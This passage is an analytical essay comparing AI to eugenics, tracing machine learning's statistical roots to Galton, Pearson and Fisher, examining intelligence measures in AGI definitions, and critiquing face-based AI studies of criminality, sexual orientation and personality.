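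The other objection is that eugenics would have been wrong even if the science had been good. Even if a severe condition were caused by one gene and doctors could diagnose it without error, a state that sterilised affected people against their will would still be operating on them for other people's benefit and making a decision that was theirs to make. This objection does not depend on hindsight. *The Sterilisation of the Unfit*, an unsigned article from 1913, accepted that insanity and feeble-mindedness were hereditary, but protested that sterilisation would take away "the natural right to reproduce one's kind".

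In *Buck v. Bell*, Holmes argued that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. He treated both as small bodily intrusions for the public good. But sterilisation permanently ended Carrie Buck's ability to have children, whereas vaccination causes no lasting loss. The difference matters because that loss was the harm people objected to. A defender of forced sterilisation could reply that preventing enough suffering would justify even this, and better knowledge of genetics cannot settle that dispute.

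### What weakened eugenics

Paul rejects the claim, often made by geneticists and textbook authors, that scientific progress ended eugenics. The main objection is the timing. Scientists, many of them eugenicists, had made the relevant discoveries by 1918, but Germany, Japan and the Scandinavian countries adopted compulsory sterilisation laws between 1933 and 1940. Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* notes that most geneticists still opposed reproduction by affected people after they understood the arithmetic.

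The historian Nils Roll-Hansen gives science more of the credit, and notes that discoveries can be slow to influence practice. Paul accepts that this is possible, and admits that her evidence comes mostly from a few famous geneticists. Most plausibly, people who already had other reasons to object found arguments in science. In the 1920s most people took the arithmetic as a reason to look for hidden carriers, but by the 1970s it seemed to prove that eugenics was futile. Paul attributes the change to people having come to value individual rights more highly.

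Revulsion at Nazi crimes discredited eugenics after 1945, but not completely. In the 1950s and 1960s several eminent scientists, including Francis Crick and Linus Pauling, called for some control over human reproduction. They worried that medicine was keeping people with harmful genes alive and that nuclear tests were causing mutations. Paul thinks the movements for civil rights, patients' rights and women's rights did more lasting damage to eugenics, because they made reproduction a private matter in which the state should not interfere.

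Sterilisation continued for decades after the war. Alberta sterilised about 2,800 people under a law it repealed in 1972, and California's programme lasted until 1979. The Supreme Court has never expressly overruled *Buck v. Bell*. Slattery counts 31 US states whose laws still allow doctors to sterilise some disabled people without their consent.

### Whether free choice can be eugenics

Since the late 1950s parents have gained ways to test a fetus for genetic conditions and, later, to choose among embryos. Some philosophers call leaving these choices to parents "liberal eugenics", a term Nicholas Agar used in defending the policy. Others think the word "eugenics" doesn't apply. Walter Bodmer, a former student of Fisher's, and his co-authors argue in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* that parents now choose for their own sake and their children's, not for the benefit of society. Historians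 have criticised the article as a defence of Fisher's eugenics, but the distinction it draws doesn't depend on one's opinion of Fisher.

Slattery also denies that such choices are eugenics, because nobody forces them on parents and they serve no plan for a biologically perfect society. He still condemns them, arguing that parents who end a pregnancy because of Down syndrome are acting on false beliefs about how happy disabled people are, in a society that gives families too little support.

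Paul observes that each side in the debate over genetic testing defines eugenics in a way that suits its politics. Critics prefer a broad definition that links testing to past abuses, while supporters prefer a narrow one that doesn't. Galton's definition supports the critics' broad usage, since "all influences" need not involve force.

Voluntary sterilisation doesn't fit neatly under either definition. Aylward and McGuire found 47 enquiries about sterilisation in the Eugenics Society's files for 1930 to 1936. Nine came from people who considered themselves disabled and did not want to pass on a condition. One of them, "Mr H", had been born with deformed hands and feet. Members of the Society's council paid for his operation in 1931, and the Society then used his story in its campaign. He seems to have made a free choice, and he supported the Society's aims. By contrast, a government committee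 that endorsed "voluntary" sterilisation in the 1930s would have let a parent or guardian consent for a patient who could not.

If nobody is compelled, the main objection to the sterilisation laws no longer applies. The objection that some people are ranking other lives as less worth living can still apply, but only to private choices that express such a ranking. A parent may want to spare a child pain without thinking that disabled people are worth less.

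### Properties that a comparison with AI could rest on

Someone who compares an AI system to eugenics could have any of these properties in mind.

- A doubtful measure that officials treat as a fact about a person, as they did with "feeble-mindedness". Software that scores job applicants or borrowers may share this property.
- Circumstances mistaken for inborn nature. Goddard's family trees could not separate poverty from heredity, and a model trained on records of past disadvantage may lead its users to make the same mistake.
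- A ranking of human worth, which better measurement would not excuse. A system that ranks people for one task doesn't necessarily rank their worth.
- Power over people who cannot refuse or appeal. It depends on the employer or agency that uses an AI system more than on the system's design.
- Scientific prestige and precise numbers that hide weak assumptions, like Fisher's 17.4 per cent. Claims about almost any kind of AI could share this property, and so could claims about many harmless technologies.
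- A plan to improve or replace the human population. This could apply to some people's hopes for AGI, including those of some transhumanists.

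## Does machine learning inherit anything from eugenic statistics?

Francis Galton and his successors developed several basic tools of statistics while studying heredity. Programmers still use those tools in machine learning, in which a computer derives rules from data instead of following rules a person wrote. Williams bases the book's claim of descent on this history. Testing the claim means finding out what AI researchers took from eugenicists and whether any of it brings a eugenic assumption into present-day systems.

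### What the eugenicists contributed

Galton wanted to know how far children inherit their parents' qualities. In 1886 he compared the heights of adult children with their parents' average height. When the parents' average was 3 inches above the norm, their children averaged only about 2 inches above it. Galton called this "regression towards mediocrity", which is how the word "regression" entered statistics, according to *Orthogonal and Linear Regressions and Pencils of Confocal Quadrics* (2022). The finding mattered for eugenics because it suggested that the children of exceptional parents would be less exceptional. Regression now means fitting a line or curve that predicts one quantity from others.

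Galton also introduced correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities vary together. Karl Pearson, a mathematician at University College London (UCL), gave it the formula that statisticians use today, whose values range from −1 to 1. *Karl Pearson and the Logic of Science* (2019) describes Galton as Pearson's protector, benefactor and role model. In 1903 Pearson reported that siblings correlated at about 0.5 in both physical traits and mental traits, the latter rated by their teachers, and he concluded that heredity was equally strong in both. But siblings usually share a home as well as parents, and a correlation cannot separate the effects of the home from those of heredity.

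Ronald Fisher set out the method of maximum likelihood in 1922 and discriminant analysis in 1936. Discriminant analysis finds the weighted sum of several measurements that best separates two groups. Fisher chose the weights that maximize the squared difference between the group averages relative to the variation within the groups. He published the method in the *Annals of Eugenics*, but his example used measurements of iris petals and sepals. According to *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (2023), he later described the paper as working through "a practical numerical example arising in plant taxonomy". Fisher mentioned at the start of the paper that two colleagues had already tried the idea on human jawbones and skulls, but neither that work nor the iris example was about who should have children.

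The psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a single factor, *g* or general intelligence, affected all the scores. His original question was psychological, but in 1912 he and Bernard Hart imagined an official index of every child's intelligence, with a minimum score for the right to vote and to have children.

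### What survives, and what came from elsewhere

Much of this is still in use. In *No Intelligence Without Statistics*, Fokoué (2025) argues that the core of AI has always been statistical. The clearest example is maximum likelihood, which selects the model settings that make the observed data most probable. Developers first train a language model this way, adjusting it to give high probability to the words that came next in its training text. They usually then adjust chatbots by other methods, including reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

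Neural networks also build on regression. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. With the right curve, this is the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Fokoué therefore describes a deep network as a stack of regression models.

However, regression depends on an older method, least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Adrien-Marie Legendre published it in 1805 in a work on the orbits of comets, and Carl Friedrich Gauss developed it for astronomy. When Pearson and his colleague Udny Yule worked out the theory of correlation in the 1890s, they could use much of Gauss's mathematics immediately, according to *Theory of Probability and Statistics as Exemplified in Short Dictums* (2021). But an astronomer wants to remove the scatter in a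 set of measurements to find a star's true position, whereas Galton and Pearson were interested in the scatter itself, because it consisted of differences between people.

Astronomers also used correlation. *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) notes that Jacobus Kapteyn gave an "astronomical" version of the coefficient in 1912. His work shows that correlation was useful to people who had no interest in heredity, though it doesn't prove that astronomers would have invented it without Galton, who came first.

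Neural networks have other origins. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as logical switches in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt built a machine that learned from examples in the late 1950s. Fokoué also credits Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace, who worked on probability long before Galton, and Claude Shannon's theory of information. Part of machine learning's mathematics therefore does descend from eugenic statistics, but eugenics was only one of several sources.

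### When origins matter

The genetic fallacy is judging an idea by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its tail. Chemists accept the structure because of later evidence, and the dream is not evidence for or against it. Similarly, Galton's views on breeding are no reason to think regression gives wrong answers.

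Origins can still matter when the only reason to believe something is a person's word, because that person's honesty is then relevant. This is why historians' doubts about Henry Goddard's family trees are an objection to his conclusions. Origins also matter when people still rely on an assumption that the originators made. To show this, a critic has to name the assumption, find it in a present-day system and explain what would change without it. That criticism would be just as good if nobody knew the history, but history can suggest where to look and explain why an assumption went unexamined for so long.

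### The mathematics

From 1919 Fisher worked at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station, where he used regression to study how rainfall affected wheat yields. The calculation is the same whether the data are about wheat or children, so any eugenic assumption in the formula would also have to be present when it is applied to wheat.

Yacoby (2026), in *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts*, describes a course that invites students to look for such an assumption in maximum likelihood. Yacoby teaches at Wellesley College, and argues that the method favours the majority because it minimises average error. A small example shows how. Suppose that the right prediction is 10 for each of 90 people and 20 for each of another 10 people, but the model has to give everyone the same number. Least squares gives the same answer as maximum likelihood if the errors follow a bell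 curve, so the best number *c* is the one that minimises

90(*c* − 10)² + 10(*c* − 20)².

The prediction is 11, which is wrong by 1 for each person in the majority and by 9 for each person in the minority.

The flaw can do harm if someone uses the number to decide a patient's treatment, but it didn't come from eugenics. Legendre's method of 1805 would also have given 11 if the 100 numbers had been readings from two telescopes. The harm arises because the modeller treats two different groups as one, and a better model can remove it. Yacoby has students add a hidden variable to the model and work out whether this solves the problem.

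Yacoby makes a stronger argument about how people present the mathematics. In 1925 Pearson and Margaret Moul appealed to "the cold light of statistical inquiry" to support their claim that Jewish immigrant girls were intellectually inferior, in a paper meant to influence immigration policy. People now say that large neural networks let the data speak for itself. Yacoby replies that, in theory, very large networks work like kernel regression, a method in which a person chooses how the model combines past examples to make a prediction. Human choices remain but are harder to see. The inherited assumption would be that a calculation about people is neutral because it is a calculation. This is a belief about the mathematics rather than part of it, and many people who were not eugenicists have held it, but it helped eugenicists avoid scrutiny.

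Other habits that critics trace to eugenics are older. Pearson thought science should describe associations and not look for causes, and many machine learning systems also predict without explaining. But he set out this philosophy in *The Grammar of Science*, before he took up statistics. In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane objects that researchers reduce complex and ambiguous behaviour to a single representation, and traces this tendency to Descartes and Newton.

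### Intelligence as a single quantity

Spearman's *g* is a better candidate for an assumption that survives in machine learning. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) calls human intelligence an ill-defined concept based on race science and on the idea that a single number can represent a person's abilities. If AI researchers rely on that idea when they define AGI, they may have inherited its mistakes.

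One mistake is to treat *g* as the cause of people's scores. Spearman was right that scores on different mental tests usually correlate, but in 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that this can happen without any general ability. Suppose that people have 100 unrelated small abilities, and that each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will have about 25 abilities in common, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. A statistician can then use principal component analysis, which goes back to a paper by Pearson, to find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. For five such tests, this sum captures

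(1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 60 per cent.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a typical range of 40 to 60 per cent for tests of people. The example matches the top of that range, although it contains no general ability.

Some AI researchers make the same mistake about machines. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) criticises a group of papers that assume *g* explains human performance and then search for an equivalent in AI systems. But it also shows that definitions of AGI vary widely. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doesn't think that human-level AI has to be general at all.

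A single scale can also arise without Spearman. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here V is how well an agent π can expect to do in an environment μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. The formula gives each agent one number, so in principle one could rank all agents, although nobody can calculate K exactly. The formula uses no human test scores or correlations. Legg's thesis cites Linda Gottfredson, but the formula doesn't depend on her research.

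*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that people who predict exponential growth in AI's intelligence must assume that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) recounts how psychologists moved from Spearman's single factor towards theories of many abilities. It rates the language models of the time as strong in language but mediocre to hopeless in other kinds of intelligence.

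Krakauer tested the assumption on AI models by treating them as pupils and their benchmarks as exams. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one component captured 90 per cent of the variation in scores, far more than in people. This is partly because later models tend to be better at everything and developers train their models on overlapping data. On a set of four benchmarks, the figure was 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent for those released from September 2024, when models specialised in reasoning appeared. The second figure comes from only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so one component would capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. The fall is therefore suggestive, but its size is unreliable.

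### The "Sparks" episode and the AGI score

In March 2023 Microsoft researchers argued in the paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" that OpenAI's GPT-4 showed early signs of AGI. They took their definition of intelligence from a December 1994 statement in the *Wall Street Journal* that called it "a very general mental capability", including reasoning, planning and learning from experience.

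Gottfredson had drafted that statement in response to criticism of *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray that made controversial claims about race and intelligence. She invited 131 researchers to sign, and 52 did. The definition was the first of 25 points. Others asserted that intelligence tests are not culturally biased and that the average IQ of Black Americans was about 85, compared with 100 for white Americans. The statement also said the reasons for the gap were unsettled, though one critic, the psychologist Donald Campbell, thought its arrangement implied a genetic cause.

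Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected online. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed the episode again in December 2025 on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. They said that the Microsoft team had not read the statement's second page, and Hanna recalled that the team cited the statement until Bender pointed out the problem. The revised paper instead says there is no generally agreed definition, and uses an informal one that focuses on reasoning, planning and learning from experience.

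Those three abilities were all in the 1994 definition, so the revision changed the source more than the content. Critics can conclude that the authors removed an embarrassing citation and kept the idea. But the list of abilities includes nothing about race or heredity, and the team tested GPT-4 on a variety of tasks without calculating a general intelligence score. The episode is good evidence that the authors were careless about a source, but weak evidence that their experiments depended on race science.

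*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, uses more of the psychology of intelligence testing. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, and draws on a theory named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It tests ten equally weighted areas, including memory, reasoning and vision. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent.

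Hanna and Bender point out that critics have accused Cattell of promoting eugenics and that Carroll signed the 1994 statement. These facts alone prove nothing about the ten tests. But Hanna and Bender also argue that adding up abilities and ranking the totals is a eugenic project even if nobody involved has ever supported eugenics. This argument avoids the genetic fallacy. Bender adds that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine.

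The best defence of a total score is that it can be a convenient summary. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that someone can use *g* as shorthand for correlated scores without believing that it causes them. The AGI paper also publishes the ten separate scores and emphasises how uneven they are. Its subjects are programs, so a low score takes no rights away from anyone, whereas Spearman and Hart's index would have been used to deny people the right to have children.

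This difference separates the scale from the harm that eugenics did, as long as people use it only for machines. The difference matters less once the scale defines what a normal human mind is. A blind adult who took the ten tests would lose most or all of the points for vision and could not reach 100 per cent, even though nobody would doubt their general intelligence. Giving vision a tenth of the total is a judgement about which abilities count. An employer who used such a total to choose between workers would rely on the same assumption as Spearman and Hart, with consequences for real people. Whether the people building AGI want to rank human beings is a separate question about their values.

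### How institutions and teachers responded

Galton left money for a professorship of eugenics at UCL, which Pearson and then Fisher held. In 2018 UCL set up an inquiry into its history of eugenics. The inquiry reported in February 2020, but several of its members refused to sign the report because they thought the inquiry had not gone far enough. That June UCL removed Galton's and Pearson's names from two lecture theatres and a building. The same month, the Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies, which represents North American statisticians, dropped Fisher's name from an award and lectureship. In January 2021 UCL apologised for its role in promoting eugenics.

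Neither institution asked statisticians to give up the methods. Naming a building or an award after someone honours them, so their views are relevant to the name in a way they aren't to a formula.

Yacoby included the history in the Wellesley course and surveyed the students anonymously. Of the 16 students, 12 responded. One had been "entirely unaware" of the influence of eugenics on statistics and found it surprising and unsettling. All 12 agreed that the mathematics had improved their understanding of the ethics, and nine agreed that the ethics had improved their understanding of the mathematics. The questions covered the course as a whole, and there was no control group or later follow-up, so the results cannot show how much the history contributed or whether students who learn it later build better models.

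## Systems that judge people by their faces

The claim that AI resembles eugenics is most plausible for physiognomic AI, which infers character, ability or inner states from a person's face or body. Some researchers in this field have openly set out to test old theories of physiognomy with software.

Physiognomy is the practice of reading character from the face. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) quotes a 1778 definition that excludes temporary signs of emotion, so a physiognomist would study the shape of a mouth but ignore a smile. In the late nineteenth century the Italian physician Cesare Lombroso applied the idea to crime, claiming that criminals were born that way and could be identified by features that recalled an earlier stage of human evolution. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) notes that scientists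 eventually rejected his work because it lacked valid control groups. Galton also looked for a criminal face by combining portraits of several convicts on a single photographic plate in the 1870s, but the blended face looked more respectable than the convicts did.

### Criminals and identity photographs

In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, tested whether software could tell criminals from other people by their faces. They collected identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men without beards or scars, and labelled 730 criminals and 1,126 non-criminals. The police had supplied or published the criminals' photographs, and 330 of these men were wanted suspects. The other photographs came from the web. The best of four programs, a neural network, put 89.5 per cent of the men in the right group. Calling everyone a non-criminal would have been right for 61 per cent.

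The two groups of photographs came from different sources, which could explain much of this. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016), Wu and Zhang say that the criminals' pictures were government-issued, while organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had taken most of the others for their websites. They cropped out clothing and tried to remove traces of the camera. When they added enough visual noise to hide any that remained, the network's accuracy fell to 77 per cent.

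They also shuffled the labels at random, and accuracy fell to 48 per cent. This shows that the programs had not just memorised the quirks of a small sample. But shuffling the labels also mixes the two sources of photographs, so the test cannot show whether the programs detected differences in the faces or in the photographs themselves.

Facial expression is another possible explanation. One of the features that best separated the groups was the angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, which was about a fifth smaller among the criminals. Smiling widens that angle, so critics suggested that the software was detecting smiles. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces, only somewhat more relaxed expressions, which one would expect in pictures for an estate agent's website.

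Like Galton, they found that averaging the criminals' faces did not produce a criminal type. The average criminal face was hardly distinguishable from the average non-criminal face. They proposed that criminals' faces vary more than other people's. They conceded that they had not controlled for social class and that accuracy would probably drop if they did. They also conceded that treating court convictions as the truth had been "a serious oversight". They opposed any practical use of the method, partly because most of the people it flagged would be innocent.

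Bowyer and colleagues showed that a program can seem to recognise criminals by detecting where their photographs came from. A 2020 paper by another team, since retracted, had named Lombroso as a motivation and reported 97 per cent accuracy in identifying criminals from their faces. All its "criminal" pictures were scans of printed police mugshots, while the rest were photographs of live people from five other collections. Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple program to separate mugshots from a collection of ordinary photographs, and it was right 96 per cent of the time. They then tested it on 689 portraits from a third collection, expecting that almost none of the people shown had a conviction. The program classified 63 per cent of them as criminals.

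This shows that a program can be highly accurate on such a test without detecting anything about crime. It doesn't prove that Wu and Zhang's network did the same thing, because their two sets of photographs were more alike.

The label "criminal" is also a problem. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photographs of one man, taken before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. Labelling all five "criminal" assumes that he was born a criminal. Labelling only some of them assumes that planning a crime, committing it or being convicted changes a person's face. A change in the law can also change who counts as a criminal without changing anyone's face, as with marijuana in many US states.

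Bowyer and colleagues suggest better experiments for researchers who remain unconvinced. One would compare pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record, and another would compare similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. The group photographs would more fairly test Lombroso's theory that criminality is inborn, because identical twins share whatever is inborn.

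### Sexual orientation and dating profiles

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University tested whether software could tell from photographs of faces if people were gay or straight, in a study that caused an uproar in 2017. They used about 35,000 photographs from a US dating website. Everyone in the study was white, and their sexual orientation was self-reported. The software was given photographs of two people of the same sex, one gay and one straight, and had to pick out the gay one, so guessing would be right half the time. With one photograph of each person, it was right for 81 per cent of the pairs of men and 71 per cent of the pairs of women. With five photographs of each, the figures rose to 91 and 83 per cent.

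The two researchers noted that gay men in the sample tended to have narrower jaws and longer noses, and linked this to a theory about hormones before birth. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed simpler explanations. Photographing a face from slightly below enlarges the chin and shortens the nose, and they thought straight men tended to take selfies from that angle.

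They also surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. Straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians did, and young straight men were more likely to have beards or moustaches than young gay men. For pairs of one straight woman and one lesbian, guessing that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and tossing a coin if both or neither did, was right 63 per cent of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, such as whether they wore lipstick or worked outdoors, raised this to 70 per cent, almost the same as the software's 71.

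So make-up and habits could explain the whole result for women, although the survey covered different people from those in the photographs. The essay gives no such figure for men, for whom the software was more accurate.

Kosinski and Wang, in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, reply that the software did about as well on Facebook pictures, and that two other teams have replicated the study with their own data. But people usually choose their Facebook pictures too. In an earlier study, people judging Facebook photographs identified gay men with 58 per cent accuracy when the men had posted the pictures themselves, and 52 per cent when friends had posted them. A replication makes it unlikely that the result was a fluke, but to rule out grooming and pose, someone would have to photograph everyone in the same way.

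Kosinski and Wang present their work as a warning about privacy, and that warning doesn't depend on their claims about jaws or hormones. A government that persecutes gay men can use a program that identifies them by how they trim their beards. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that the privacy concern remains, but they blame mass surveillance more than AI. The comparison with Lombroso fits the claim about face shape better than it fits the danger to privacy. His theory harmed people by attributing to them a criminal nature they didn't have, whereas this software could expose a fact they had reason to keep private.

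### Personality and pay

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the careers of 96,909 people with degrees from leading US business schools. They ran these people's LinkedIn photographs through an existing algorithm that estimates five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Its developers had trained it on volunteers' photographs and answers to a personality questionnaire, so the labels were the volunteers' descriptions of themselves.

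In the developers' tests, the photo scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at between 0.14 and 0.36. Squaring these figures shows that the photographs accounted for about 2 to 13 per cent of the variation in the answers. If both scores follow bell curves, the chance that a photograph ranks two random people in the same order as the questionnaire does is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π,

where *r* is the correlation. That comes to between 54 and 62 per cent, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

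Men whose photo scores put them in the top fifth for "desirable" personality earned 8.4 per cent more in their first job than men in the bottom fifth. For women the difference was 11.8 per cent. Controlling for race, attractiveness, age, school and features of the photograph reduced the gaps to 4.3 and 4.7 per cent. "Desirable" here means whatever mix of traits went with higher pay in the same data. A data company estimated the pay figures from each person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The study therefore links the scores to the jobs people get, but it cannot show whether they are related to pay differences between colleagues in the same job.

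Some of the relationship could exist because people's jobs affect their photographs. Software estimated that the men were 34 on average in their pictures, and they had finished their degrees at about 30, so many of them may have posed after starting a well-paid career. However, the researchers had second pictures of 273 people, usually taken years earlier, and those pictures got similar scores, which counts against this explanation. The algorithm was evidently responding to something stable, but that could be how people dress or a sign of a privileged upbringing, and the study controlled for neither. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* mentions how people present themselves in photographs as one possible link between faces and personality.

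Employers may also simply prefer certain faces. The 2026 version of *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* adds that graduates earned more when the personality traits inferred from their photos matched the demands of their occupation. This might mean that extraverts do well in jobs that need extraverts, or that people who look suited to a job get hired for it.

### Why accuracy is not enough

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Predicting an outcome correctly is some evidence of this, but a test can do so for the wrong reason. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of a collection in which every criminal wears a black hat and everyone else wears a white one, so that a program could score 100 per cent by detecting the colour of the hats.

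To establish construct validity, researchers check whether a score behaves as the trait should. A score for conscientiousness should agree with other measures of conscientiousness and differ from measures of other traits. It should also stay the same when irrelevant details change, such as the camera. The photo scores in the business school study do poorly at separating traits. The scores for extraversion and conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.70 among men, so the algorithm barely distinguished the two traits in men, but the correlation among women was 0.03. Agreeableness and conscientiousness had a correlation of −0.30 among men and 0.51 among women. Questionnaire results don't show such large differences between men and women in how traits relate to each other. The algorithm uses separate networks for men and women, and the two seem to have learned different things.

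Agreement between observers doesn't show that their judgments are accurate either. Alexander Todorov, the psychologist who co-wrote the essay on sexual orientation, has built models that predict which faces people will call trustworthy. Wu and Zhang cited that work as a reason to think that faces might reveal character. But a model of first impressions predicts what observers will think, and the observers can all be wrong. Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, criticise a study that used software to estimate trustworthiness from the faces in historical portraits.

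In the 2017 essay *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Todorov and two Google researchers argued more broadly that machine learning was reviving scientific racism. They recalled that governments had written the belief in inferior physical types into laws that blocked immigration and justified slavery. The blog Isegoria quotes this passage but calls the essay "remarkably unscientific". Their history is sound and explains why a false theory about faces is more dangerous than most false theories, but it doesn't show whether a particular correlation exists.

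Mel Andrews, Andrew Smart and Abeba Birhane argue that machine learning lets discredited ideas back into scientific journals with a new appearance of rigour. They call about two dozen papers "ML-laundered", including the one behind the business school study's algorithm, according to Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim*. They also warn that companies sell such methods to the public (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2024). One of their examples is HireVue, which makes software for video interviews. HireVue announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces.

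Stark and Hutson (2022) make the most sweeping criticism of these systems in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*. They say that the systems predict no better than random number generators and that lawmakers should abolish such systems. The claim about prediction is too strong, since the programs in all three studies beat chance on their own data, even if they did so by detecting make-up or the source of a photograph. Stark and Hutson also consider physiognomy intrinsic to any computer vision applied to human beings, but a car's software can detect a pedestrian without inferring anything about the pedestrian's character.

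Critics disagree about whether emotions can be read from faces. Bowyer and colleagues argue that they can, because particular expressions correspond to particular feelings. Stark and Hutson cite a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others, which concluded that nobody can judge emotion from a face alone. People also scowl when they concentrate and smile when they are nervous, so Barrett's view is more convincing for software that analyzes only a photograph. The European Union has largely banned emotion-recognition software at work and in schools.

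### What an employer could still say

An employer may not care whether a photo score measures what it is meant to measure, as long as it predicts who will stay in the job. Guenzel and colleagues point out that employers use the rank of an applicant's business school even though it also explains little about careers. They add that a photograph is harder to manipulate than a questionnaire, since people can find instructions online for passing personality tests. The paper impressed an economics blogger, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025).

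Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity*, argues that nobody can precisely predict complex human behaviour, even in principle. This is a good answer to vendors who promise certainty, but it doesn't rule out a small average advantage, which an employer with thousands of vacancies can profit from.

The moral objection applies even if the predictions are useful. The advantage is an average over many hires, but the harm falls on particular applicants, who lose a job because of a face they cannot easily change. An applicant with a poor exam result can at least take another exam. Guenzel and colleagues themselves acknowledge this harm to individuals. They note that a company could adjust its software to select equal shares of each race and sex, but this would not help a white man whom it rejected because other white men with similar faces had done badly. They add that such screening gives people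 less reason to improve, since someone who becomes more conscientious will still have the same face.

The employer could reply that interviewers already judge people by their faces, and that a company can audit software more easily than an interviewer's prejudices. This is partly true, but it is a better argument for hiding photographs from interviewers than for having software score the photographs. If many employers bought the same software, they could all reject the same person, whereas interviewers differ in their prejudices. If the scores predict careers because recruiters have always favoured certain faces, an employer who uses the scores is automating that favouritism.

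The objection has the same structure as the one to forced sterilisation, which would have been wrong even if the genetics had been right. The harm here is much smaller, because the applicant misses out on a job rather than losing the ability to have children, but it could become serious for someone every employer rejects.

### Where the resemblance stops

Anita Say Chan's *Predatory Data* (2025) makes a much broader comparison, connecting the data-gathering and prediction of today's technology companies with the American eugenicists who compiled data on immigrants and poor people to argue for excluding them. The comparison works well where an institution uses scores to exclude people who have no say in how the scores are used. It works less well for data-gathering in general, and Chan's history includes a counterexample. In the 1890s the residents of Hull House, a settlement house in Chicago,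 also counted and classified poor immigrants, but they surveyed their neighbours' wages and nationalities to press for social reform. The comparison therefore depends on who controls the data and for what purpose.

Predictive policing shows the same difference. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) discusses PredPol, a program that used a neighbourhood's history of reported crime to produce risk scores for small areas, which police could use to plan patrols. Residents of high-scoring areas, who were disproportionately Black or Latino, came under closer surveillance and could not contest the score. Construct validity is a problem here too, because police record more crime where they patrol more. A high score can therefore lead to more patrols, more recorded crime and another high score.

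But PredPol scored places, and its users didn't have to believe, as Lombroso did, that people's bodies revealed their nature. It resembles eugenics in that officials treated a doubtful number as a fact about people who had no way to appeal. Lombroso's theory adds little to that criticism, and the earlier policing of the same neighbourhoods would be a closer historical comparison.

Da Hora mainly criticizes facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. In her example, a system reduces a scene of about two million pixel values to a cropped face, then to 512 numbers, then to one score for how similar two faces are. She argues that the reduction itself does harm, before anyone infers anything about character, because institutions then trust the numbers over the person. She thinks better accuracy would not solve this, and that institutions should stop using such numbers to decide people's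 rights and access.

Da Hora has identified a real danger, since someone whom the police wrongly match may find it hard to prove the computer made a mistake. Still, a match has a right answer that others can check, such as whether the woman at the border is the woman in the passport, while the label "born criminal" never had one. People also unlock their own phones with their faces without losing any rights, which suggests that the harm depends on who uses the match and whether the person matched can appeal. In reply to a similar objection about thermometers, she argues that measuring faces cannot be separated from a history in which some people's faces counted as deviant. That history is a good reason to distrust police use of the technology, but it doesn't show that unlocking a phone with it does harm.

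People who build face-matching systems can also be interested in physiognomy. Vareschi (2025), in *Facial Recognition and Eighteenth-Century Afterlives*, recounts that Hoan Ton-That, who created the face-matching company Clearview AI, discussed physiognomy with an associate in 2016. The technologies also overlap, because Wang and Kosinski's software worked from the numbers that an ordinary facial recognition program produces. A company that stores those numbers to check identities could later use them to guess at private traits.

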